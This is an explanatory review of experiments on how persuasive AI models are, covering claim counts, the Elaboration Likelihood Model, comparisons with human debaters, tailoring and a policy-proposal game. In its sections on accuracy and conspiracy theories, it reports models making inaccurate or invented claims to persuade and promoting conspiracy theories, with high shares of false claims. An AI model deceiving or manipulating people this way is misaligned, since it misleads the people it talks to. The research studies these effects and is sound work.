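Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give three reasons why people who read more claims might change their minds more. Each claim may move the reader a little further. More claims may also raise the odds that one of them matters to the reader, as when a resident who doesn't care about clean air does care about ambulances getting through. Finally, readers may treat the number of claims as a cue that the case is strong.

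A reader who treats the number of claims as a cue has taken the peripheral route, while a reader persuaded by the claims together, or by one of them, has responded to their content. The table shows what we would expect under the ELM in each case.

| Explanation | Adding weak claims | Readers with more at stake | Readers who know little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims add up | Little gain, or a loss | Respond more to good claims and less to poor ones | Move more, because more of the claims are new to them |
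| One claim hits home | Little gain | Respond more to good claims and less to poor ones | Move more, because more of the claims are new to them |
| Number is a cue | As much gain as from strong claims | Respond less to number | Move more, because they cannot judge the claims |

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing strong claims with weak ones, and readers who have much at stake with readers who have little. Comparing only conversations with many and few claims does not distinguish them, and neither does finding that people who know little about an issue are easier to persuade.

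### Eight prompts

The largest body of evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight randomly assigned prompts. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt called for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Five others each called for a different strategy: telling stories, showing that other people agreed, connecting the issue with the user's core moral values (*moral reframing*), drawing out the user's views before arguing (*deep canvassing*), or using the rhetoric of British parliamentary debates. The eighth described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

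The information prompt did best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies may suit human persuaders better than language models. Tailoring the conversation to the user never added more than a point.

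The researchers then had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points (plausible range 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a very wide plausible range (0.09 to 0.99).

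This design is better than comparing wordy models with terse ones because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, though they did not assign the number of claims. They asked for quality as well as quantity in the information prompt, so the 0.30 attributed to the number of claims also includes the effect of any improvement in the arguments and of anything else the prompt changed, such as how expert the model sounded.

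Another result suggests that number was only part of the story. The researchers trained a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of several candidate replies will persuade most, and used it to choose the replies of two Llama models. This raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for

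$$1.15 \times 0.30 \approx 0.35 \text{ points},$$

or about 15% of the gain. The reward model may have picked replies with better arguments, or replies that persuaded people for some reason unrelated to argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues connect their findings to the ELM, which they read as holding that substantive information can be especially persuasive. The model predicts this for readers who scrutinise the information and find it good, but it also predicts that a long list of trivial facts may impress readers who do not scrutinise them. The success of the information prompt is compatible with both explanations.

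### AI against practised human persuaders

If AI is persuasive because of volume, AI should beat people who argue well but type slowly. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with ten British policy proposals, using the same before-and-after design. Participants exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader without learning which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. All the AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt.

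All the human persuaders except the random crowd-workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers found the best crowd-workers through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals themselves. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

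| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd-workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd-workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the main analysis, no individual crowd-worker or debater had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts, so AI's larger effect does not seem to be merely the result of humans choosing the wrong kind of appeal.

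For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it, with both leads calculated in the same way. The debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

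The researchers also limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of human replies. Before coaching, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI wrote about 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points (plausible range 2.8 to 5.5). The estimated difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was then 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

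Across 13 conditions with human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than the number of words did. But this is a correlation between a few group averages, so other differences between the conditions could explain it. Conditions with more claims also tended to have longer and faster messages, and some had a different kind of persuader.

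The coached debaters fit this pattern less well. They made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6, which implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, or the debaters may have done something else that helped persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims and included the constrained AI, human persuaders were 1.4 points ahead of AI, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Without the constrained AI, they were 0.9 points behind, which could easily be chance.

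### Twenty-five fewer claims

The 2025 figure gives a prediction of what the constraint should have cost. The AI made about 25 fewer claims, so at 0.30 points each

$$(37 - 12) \times 0.30 = 7.5 \text{ points}.$$

The observed loss was 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. Uncertainty in the two estimates does not explain the difference between them, because the 2025 range implies a loss of at least 5.8 points and the observed range goes up to only 5.5.

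One possible reason is that each further claim adds less. Suppose that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, $n$, as in the 2026 analysis, and that the whole loss came from having fewer claims. Then

$$\text{effect} = a + k \ln n, \qquad k = \frac{4.2}{\ln(37/12)} \approx 3.7.$$

On this curve, a thirteenth claim would add 0.30 points and a thirty-eighth only 0.10. A straight line therefore overestimates the effect of removing claims from a conversation that already has many. But the average conversation in the 2025 study contained only 5.6 claims. At that point on the curve, one more claim would add 0.61 points, twice the 2025 estimate, so diminishing returns alone cannot reconcile the two studies.

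The figures are not strictly comparable. The 2025 slope comes from differences between prompts, while the 2026 loss comes from a limit on length and speed that also changed the rhythm of the conversation. The studies also used different models and issues, and counted claims with different automated systems. How claims are counted can matter a great deal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found an average of 35 claims per conversation, but only about 13 were concrete enough to check and relevant to the belief under discussion. The stricter count would make an effect "per claim" look almost three times as large.

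### Adding up, hitting home or looking strong

The flattening curve might seem to favour the idea that one well-chosen claim does the work, because once a reader has heard it, more claims add nothing. If each claim has a probability $p$ of being the right one for a given reader, the chance of at least one hit among $n$ claims is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.09$, the chance is 68% for 12 claims and 97% for 37, a ratio of 1.43. The constrained AI moved attitudes by about 9.7 points and the unconstrained AI by about 13.9, also a ratio of 1.43. This match is weak evidence because 0.09 was chosen to produce it. The same curve could arise if readers treat the number of facts as a cue, because the difference between 5 and 10 facts is easier to notice than the difference between 35 and 40. It could also arise if the effects of the claims add up but later claims increasingly repeat earlier ones.

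Participants' ratings also do not show whether the strength or the number of arguments matters more. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's argument strength, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only 7. This fits the view that information drives AI's advantage, but participants who were impressed by the number of facts might also have rated the arguments as strong.

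AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points for those at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th. People who cannot judge the claims may be swayed by how many there are, as the ELM would predict. But claims are also more likely to be new to people who know less, and even a perfectly rational reader would change their view more in response to new information. The difference is small, and AI kept most of its lead among the better informed.

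Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that fast, long messages may also interfere with counterarguing. A participant who thinks of an objection to the second fact in a 294-word reply has many more facts to read before answering. This would work like the distraction in the 1976 experiment, which made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. The constrained AI made fewer claims and left people a minute and a half between messages, so either change could have made it less persuasive. Repeating the experiment with long messages and slow replies would help separate the two effects. The researchers thought that a lack of scrutiny might make AI's effects fade faster than those of human persuaders, but they saw no sign of this in a follow-up.

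### Accuracy and argument strength

None of these explanations requires the claims to be true, and neither does argument strength in the ELM. Most people cannot check a statistic during a conversation. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, divide argument quality into how desirable a policy's consequences are and how probable the argument makes them seem. An invented finding that a car ban halved asthma attacks in another city would score well on both, unless the reader had reason to doubt it.

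The 2025 experiments found that accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with overall averages of 5.6 claims and 16%.

The falsehoods did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims had no additional effect on persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information also did not make it significantly more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test.

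In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy theories, where the truth mostly favours one side. They asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. They allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in the first two experiments, but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. The table gives the average change in belief towards the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale, and the share of supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

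| Chatbot | Promoting: change | Promoting: false claims | Debunking: change | Debunking: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 26.5% | 12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 22.8% | 12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 5.9% | 11.0 | 4.0% |

When the chatbot could invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. In the first experiment, participants also rated the promoting arguments as slightly stronger than the debunking ones (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more new information from them. But large shifts were more common in the debunking group, where 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting group.

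The instruction to be truthful greatly weakened promotion, partly because the chatbot stopped cooperating. In 14.8% of conversations it did not try to promote the theory, and belief then *fell* by 14.4 points. If nothing else had changed, these failures would have reduced the average effect to

$$0.852 \times 11.9 + 0.148 \times (-14.4) \approx 8.0 \text{ points}.$$

The actual effect was 4.6. Much of the decline therefore came from conversations in which the chatbot did argue for the theory, but less effectively.

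The number of claims does not easily explain that remaining decline. Averaged over both sides, conversations contained 12.6 relevant, checkable claims without the instruction and 12.0 with it. At 0.30 points per claim, that difference would account for about 0.2 points. The instruction apparently led the chatbot to use weaker claims. This is some of the best evidence that the content of AI's claims matters as well as their number, but it is indirect. The instruction may also have made the wording more cautious, and the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment.

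These results help explain why accuracy mattered so little in the political experiments. Both sides of an ordinary policy dispute can usually find true facts to cite, so a persuader gains little by inventing more. Someone arguing that the moon landing was fake has fewer true facts to cite. But true claims can still mislead, for example when a chatbot mentions a suspicious coincidence and leaves out the ordinary explanation. In the first two experiments, the promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points.

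Models that made more false claims were not reliably more persuasive either. In a fourth experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 23.2 points with 41% of its supporting claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points with 89% false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

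### Confident wording

A competing explanation for AI's advantage is that it sounds more certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people answered ten two-choice quiz questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when arguing for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%).

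The researchers looked for features of the text that could account for this lead. Claude used more *maximisers*, words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. Of the five features in the researchers' model, only maximisers made a statistically significant contribution, accounting for 1.4 percentage points of Claude's lead of about 8.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that confidence matters more than volume. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. The estimated contribution of word count was 4.8 points, more than three times that of maximisers, but the estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. The study also didn't randomise wording, and Liu and colleagues warn that maximisers may be a proxy for other features of Claude's writing. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used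 maximisers even more often than Claude but had no significant overall advantage over human persuaders.

In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, AI used fewer maximisers than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for confident and cautious wording did not reduce its advantage. AI therefore does not need to sound more certain than human persuaders to be more persuasive, at least about policy. The quiz result may still hold in that setting. Quiz takers wanted to be right but often could not check the answer, and according to the ELM, people with motivation but little ability rely on cues. A short exchange about a trivia question also leaves less room for evidence than a 15-minute one about taxation.

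The quiz also shows that accuracy matters when people can recognise an error. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Participants in a political conversation rarely get such a clear sign that the model is wrong.

### The experiment that is missing

No single experiment with AI-written messages appears to have independently varied the number of claims, their strength and the reader's involvement. Each of the studies above changed several things at once. The information prompt called for more facts and better ones, the constrained AI was both slower and briefer, and the instruction to be truthful changed both the arguments and how readily the chatbot made them.

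A suitable experiment could use a proposal to ban cars from a city centre. A language model would write messages with 6 or 24 claims, and a separate group of careful readers would sort the claims into strong and weak. Half of the participants would read that the ban might start in their own city next year, and the other half that it might start in a distant city in ten years. Neutral description would make the 6-claim messages as long as the 24-claim ones, and all participants would have the same time to read.

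If the number of claims works as a cue, 24 weak claims should persuade the distant group more than 6 weak ones, and perhaps more than 6 strong ones. The same 24 weak claims should have little effect on residents of the city, or even backfire. If people in both groups respond mainly to strong claims, that would be evidence against the cue explanation. To test whether the effects of strong claims add up or a single claim produces the change, researchers could give each participant a random selection of strong claims and check whether attitude change follows the total of the claims' ratings or only the highest rating.

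Fixed messages would not capture how a chatbot in a real conversation chooses its next claim in response to the last objection. An experiment with fixed messages would also need many readers, because a difference that depends on three factors at once is much harder to detect than an average effect. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 recruited thousands of people, so recruiting enough readers is feasible.

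## Conversation and personal tailoring

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to each objection and choose arguments to suit the person it is talking to. There are good reasons to expect both abilities to make it more persuasive. Someone who has to reply to an argument probably thinks about it more than someone who skims it, and a parent may care more about how a car ban affects the walk to school than about how it affects shopkeepers. Experiments disagree about how much conversation adds, and most of those that measured political attitudes found that tailoring added little.

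### A test of elaboration

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of elaboration with AI-written messages. It reports two experiments from May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial social and political topics. Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after the intervention. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four treatments, in which GPT-4 argued against the position the person had taken, or to a control group that read or chatted about board games.

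| Treatment | What GPT-4 did | Knew the participant's background |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one persuasive message | No |
| Tailored message | Wrote one message to suit the participant | Yes |
| Direct persuasion | Argued its case in a six-turn conversation | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Asked questions over six turns to draw out the participant's own reasons for changing | Yes |

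The background information included age, religion, income, occupation and political party. GPT-4 had to use these details without mentioning them. Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique for helping people talk themselves into a change, and the prompt for it barred GPT-4 from introducing new arguments.

Argyle and colleagues predicted that persuasion would increase in the order of the table. They expected tailored arguments to fit the person better, a conversation to make people think more about the arguments, and an interview to avoid the resistance people put up when contradicted. But the generic message, the tailored message and direct persuasion all moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups, with no reliable difference between them. The motivational interview tended to do worst and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

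GPT-4 had information about the participant's background in both kinds of conversation, so comparing direct persuasion with the generic message mixes the effect of conversation with that of tailoring. The tailored message is a better comparison, and conversation was not reliably more persuasive than that either.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 used better arguments in some treatments than in others. They had a language model summarise in one sentence the main argument each participant received, then compared the meanings of the summaries. The summaries overlapped heavily across treatments, although the full texts differed. The treatments therefore differed more in format than in argument, which would have been hard to achieve with human persuaders.

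### What the result implies for the ELM

The conversation was meant to increase elaboration, or how much participants thought about the arguments, but the article reports no measure of it. After the treatment, participants rated their attitudes, their confidence in them and how persuasive the treatment had been. They also said how likely they were to vote for a candidate who shared GPT-4's position, how they saw their opponents, and who they thought had written the text. A participant who typed "I disagree" in all six turns could have thought less about the arguments than someone who read a single message carefully. Many Americans also care about immigration, so those who read a message may already have been thinking about as hard as they were going to.

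Even if conversation made people think more, its effect on agreement would depend on the strength of the arguments, as in the 1981 exam experiment. Argyle and colleagues tested no weak arguments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong message moves readers by 4 points and a weak one by 2, while the same arguments in conversation move them by 5 and 0. Conversation then lowers the average from 3 points to 2.5 but widens the gap between strong and weak arguments from 2 points to 5. The ELM predicts a wider gap when people scrutinize arguments more closely, and an experiment that measured only the average would miss it.

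This defence has limits, because the prompts asked GPT-4 for the strongest possible case, and the ELM predicts that thinking more about strong arguments leads to more agreement. Its defenders would have to add that people who began on the other side did not find the arguments strong, or that they used the extra thinking to produce objections. Argyle and colleagues mention that possibility, and it is plausible for topics this divisive, but a thought-listing task would be needed to show that it happened.

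The failure of the motivational interview is easier to reconcile with the model. Participants could draw only on what they already knew, which had led most of them to the opposite view, so thinking harder gave them few new reasons to change. Deep canvassing, which also begins by drawing out the person's views, did poorly too in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Argyle and colleagues argue that the theories behind elaboration and tailoring need at least some revision, because the differences that both theories led them to expect did not appear. They add that anyone who finds other kinds of conversation or tailoring that work should explain why those succeed when these common ones do not. This is a fair demand because a theory that can explain any result after the fact is of little use in planning a campaign.

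Their suggestion that argument quality matters more than elaboration goes beyond their evidence, because their design kept the arguments similar and so could not show how much quality matters. Even if true, it would not contradict the ELM, which holds that careful readers are swayed by the quality of arguments.

The researchers also caution that a short chat is only one route to elaboration, and that people might respond differently to longer or repeated conversations, to a persuader they meet in person, or to an issue they have their own reasons to think about. They took their second measurement straight after the treatment, so the experiments don't show whether attitudes formed in conversation last longer.

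### Conversation against a single message

Hackenburg and colleagues reached a different result in their 2025 experiments, in which some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than its message, a gain of 41%. With GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. Dividing each gain in points by the percentage gives the effect of the message alone:

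$$\frac{2.94}{0.41} \approx 7.2, \qquad \frac{3.60}{0.52} \approx 6.9.$$

| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Topics | Immigration and schools in the US | A wide range of British political issues |
| Conversation | Six turns, lasting a few minutes at most | Two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes |
| Effect of a message | About 2.5 to 4 points | About 7 points |
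| Effect of a persuasive conversation | About 2.5 to 4 points | About 10 points |

The messages alone had about twice the effect in the British study as in the American one, so something other than conversation must separate the two studies. Newer models may have written better messages. The topics probably mattered too. The British team chose issues with moderate initial support for its first experiment, which left room for movement, whereas the American team chose divisive ones. The gap is more puzzling because the American participants nearly always heard the side they had not taken, and in the British study the people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved most.

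The conflict over conversation is smaller than it looks. If conversation raised persuasion by 41% to 52% in the American experiments as well, a message worth 2.5 to 4 points would gain only

$$0.41 \times 2.5 \approx 1.0 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.52 \times 4 \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain proportionally similar to the British one, but they would almost certainly have detected a gain of 3 points. Their data show no sign of a smaller gain either, since single messages did better than conversations in some comparisons.

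Time and volume are the most obvious explanations for the British gain, since a nine-minute conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message. At the study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, a gain of 2.94 points would take about ten extra claims. The average conversation contained fewer than that, though GPT-4.5 made many claims when its prompt asked for facts. Volume may therefore explain part of the gain, but it is hard to say how much without a count of the claims in the messages. The message takes about a minute to read, yet it had about 70% of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

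To separate the effect of conversation from that of the amount of material, researchers could show some participants the transcript of another person's conversation. These participants would read the same words, but the chatbot would be answering someone else's objections. If they were persuaded as much as the people who had the conversations, taking part would add nothing. If they were persuaded less, researchers would still need to find out whether the difference came from the relevance of the replies or the act of replying.

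Conversation can also work against the persuader, because people who take part produce arguments of their own. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans each defended a randomly assigned side in a short debate. In three of the four conditions, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued for. Someone who writes objections for ten minutes may come to believe them, which fits the idea that attitudes follow people's own thoughts.

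### What a match could do

Tailoring a message to a person's characteristics is often called *microtargeting* in politics and *matching* in psychology. In the ELM, a match can affect readers in several ways, as the attractive woman in the face-cream advertisement could. For example, a chatbot that knows a resident is a nurse with two young children might mention both facts when it argues for the car ban.

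If she is barely thinking about the ban, she may agree because she feels understood, in which case the match is a cue. If she is already thinking about it, feeling understood may bias her thoughts, so that she gives an unclear accident figure the benefit of the doubt. The mention of her children may also convince her that the issue deserves her attention, so that she reads the rest more closely. Finally, a safer walk to school is a reason to support the ban, and one that a neighbour without children does not have. The table gives the ELM's predictions for the first three effects, relative to a message that does not mention her circumstances.

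| Effect of the match | If the arguments are strong | If the arguments are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a cue | More agreement | More agreement |
| Biases thinking in favour | More agreement | More agreement, unless the flaws are obvious |
| Increases scrutiny | More agreement | Less agreement |

Tailoring can therefore backfire when the arguments are poor, because it draws attention to them. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an account of research by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, warns of another risk, that people may find heavily personalised messages invasive. A reader who notices that a stranger knows about her job and family may question the stranger's motives.

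The experiments with AI compare tailored and untailored versions of the best case a model can make, so their results belong in the column for strong arguments. Every row of that column predicts a gain, so a gain does not show how the match produced it. Researchers would need to tailor weak arguments as well to learn that.

### Liking a matched advertisement

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report the most favourable evidence for tailoring. In seven experiments with 1,788 people in total, versions of ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote advertisements and political appeals to suit particular traits. The prompts were very short, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the predicted direction and 20 were statistically significant,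 compared with the one or two expected by chance.

Most of these effects concern how people rated the messages. In the first experiment, 120 people compared an advertisement written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and extraverts tended to rate theirs as more effective. As with other ratings of perceived persuasiveness, this does not show that the advertisement changed anyone's opinion of the phone, or that a tailored advertisement works better than a generic one. For example, if extraverts rated their own advertisement 5 out of 7, a generic one 4.9 and the introverts' one 4, comparing the two tailored advertisements would show a one-point difference, even though tailoring improved on the generic one by only 0.1 points. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments cannot separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch.

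Their last experiment compared generic advertisements with ones that ChatGPT had tailored to the most distinctive personality trait of each of 297 people. Among participants seeing their first advertisement for a weekend in Rome, those with the tailored version rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and were willing to pay $117 more, on a scale that went up to $2,000. For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that a holiday offers more to personalise. The advertisement for extraverts promised nightlife and new friends, and the one for people low in conscientiousness promised a weekend without a schedule. These reasons to go to Rome appeal only to some people, so the match may have worked as an argument.

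Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found an advantage for political ads that matched readers' personalities, but they too measured how persuasive people thought the ads were.

### Changing attitudes with a profile

Studies that measured attitudes have mostly found a smaller benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 details about each participant and had it write a political message in real time. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more so than the others.

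Teeny and Matz responded in a letter that the question is now *when* AI can make tailored messages more persuasive, not *if*. They suggested that GPT-4 had barely adapted the messages and that ten simple demographic facts were a poor substitute for psychological traits, so they would have expected the result. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that the adaptation was slight and that their study did not show tailoring to be useless. They disputed the claim about demographics, because facts such as party, race and age strongly predict political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have. They also noted that they had measured attitude change, unlike several of the studies the letter relied on.

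Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues address part of the letter's objection. In one method, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it, which is more specific than a list of demographic facts. In another, the researchers trained models on conversations together with participants' explanations and nine demographic and political details. In a third, a reward model used the same information to choose replies. Across all methods and experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect. None of the methods used personality traits, so they may not have tested the kind of tailoring Teeny and Matz have in mind. The estimate also covers only what a profile adds, because the model could adapt to whatever the person typed even without one.

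Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit using only six facts: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, who in some debates could see these facts about them. Compared with debates between two people without them, GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (plausible range 26.0% to 160.7%). The researchers translate this into a probability:

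$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 0.644.$$

When GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This does not mean that 64.4% of people changed their minds.

The 81.2% also combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so having the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly half. The evidence for this difference is modest (*p* = 0.04), with about 150 debates for each version of GPT-4. Human debaters did no better with the same facts, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

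The difference between this result and the 0.43 points may partly be a matter of chance, since a small study that finds a significant effect is likely to overestimate it. The length of the replies may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Suppose that a claim has a 10% chance of being the one that matters to a given reader, and that tailoring doubles this to 20%. With three claims, the chance of at least one hit rises from

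$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%.$$

With 30 claims, it rises only from 96% to nearly 100%. A chatbot that can raise every issue gains little from knowing which ones the reader cares about. This explanation fits Salvi and colleagues' finding that personal facts did not change GPT-4's writing style. They suspect that the facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised. The explanation accounts less well for why tailoring failed in the single messages tested by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts, which also had little room for arguments.

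The best estimate of tailoring's effect in political conversations is the small one, because it comes from by far the largest experiments and from several methods of tailoring. Researchers can still reasonably ask when tailoring works, provided they name the conditions before they see the results. According to Kellogg Insight, Teeny and Matz now recommend using more precise information about values and preferences, and note that most studies have targeted a single trait. Researchers could easily test both more precise information and targeting several traits by measuring attitude change and comparing the results with those of a generic message.

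### Knowing what the other person wants

The policy-proposal game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* provides the strongest evidence that information about a person can matter. Persuaders had to reveal some facts about the proposals and withhold others, because revealing too much would lead a rational target to choose the wrong proposal. In some games persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, and in others they had to ask.

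When the target was a program that followed fixed values, seeing this information raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 6% to 65%. Human persuaders did no better with the information (22%) than without it (29%). In a second experiment, people played the target and earned a bonus for choosing according to values the researchers had assigned. o3 succeeded in 51% of games without the information and 66% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Human persuaders succeeded in about 35% of games either way.

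The information helped most against the program because it was exactly what determined the program's choice. A persuader who knows that the target values public trust and is indifferent to speed knows which facts to mention and which to leave out. Age or party is only a weak clue to such preferences. The experiments therefore do not contradict the 0.43-point figure, which came mostly from cruder information and from conversations in which the model did not need to hide anything.

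People could also be persuaded by messages that were not well tailored to them. In the third experiment, where the targets acted on their own values, o3 revealed about five facts per game when it could not see those values, twice as many as human persuaders did. Across all games in the experiment, o3 succeeded 66% of the time, but the researchers calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the rational program only 12% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%. The researchers suggest that people tolerated the large number of facts, or were even persuaded by it, although o3 had not selected the facts for them.

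In the second experiment, where the researchers knew the values assigned to the targets, people almost never chose a proposal that served those values worse than the one the program would have chosen, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so the targets were not necessarily careless. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, which always counted against the persuader, whereas a person might choose the persuader's favourite without being worse off. People also volunteered information about what they wanted, so a persuader could adapt to them without asking. The third experiment is the closest to ordinary persuasion, but its results are the least certain because the researchers had to estimate people's values from a survey and excluded more than half of the games.

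### What pooled studies can say about conversation

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, plausible range −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied widely between studies, so the researchers tested whether AI did better in conversations than in single messages.

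The meta-analysis compares AI's lead over people across formats. Suppose a single message moves readers by 5 points and a conversation moves them by 10, whether the persuader is AI or a person. AI's lead is then zero in both formats, so the meta-analysis would show no effect of format even though conversation doubles persuasion. If AI gained a lead in conversation only because people type slowly, the meta-analysis would show a large effect of format even if AI's own conversations and messages were equally persuasive.

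When the researchers considered only format, AI's lead was 0.05 standard deviations smaller in single messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53). When they also accounted for the model and the subject area, the difference grew to 0.49 and became highly significant. They warn that this second analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimates six quantities from 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had a larger lead over people than GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe.

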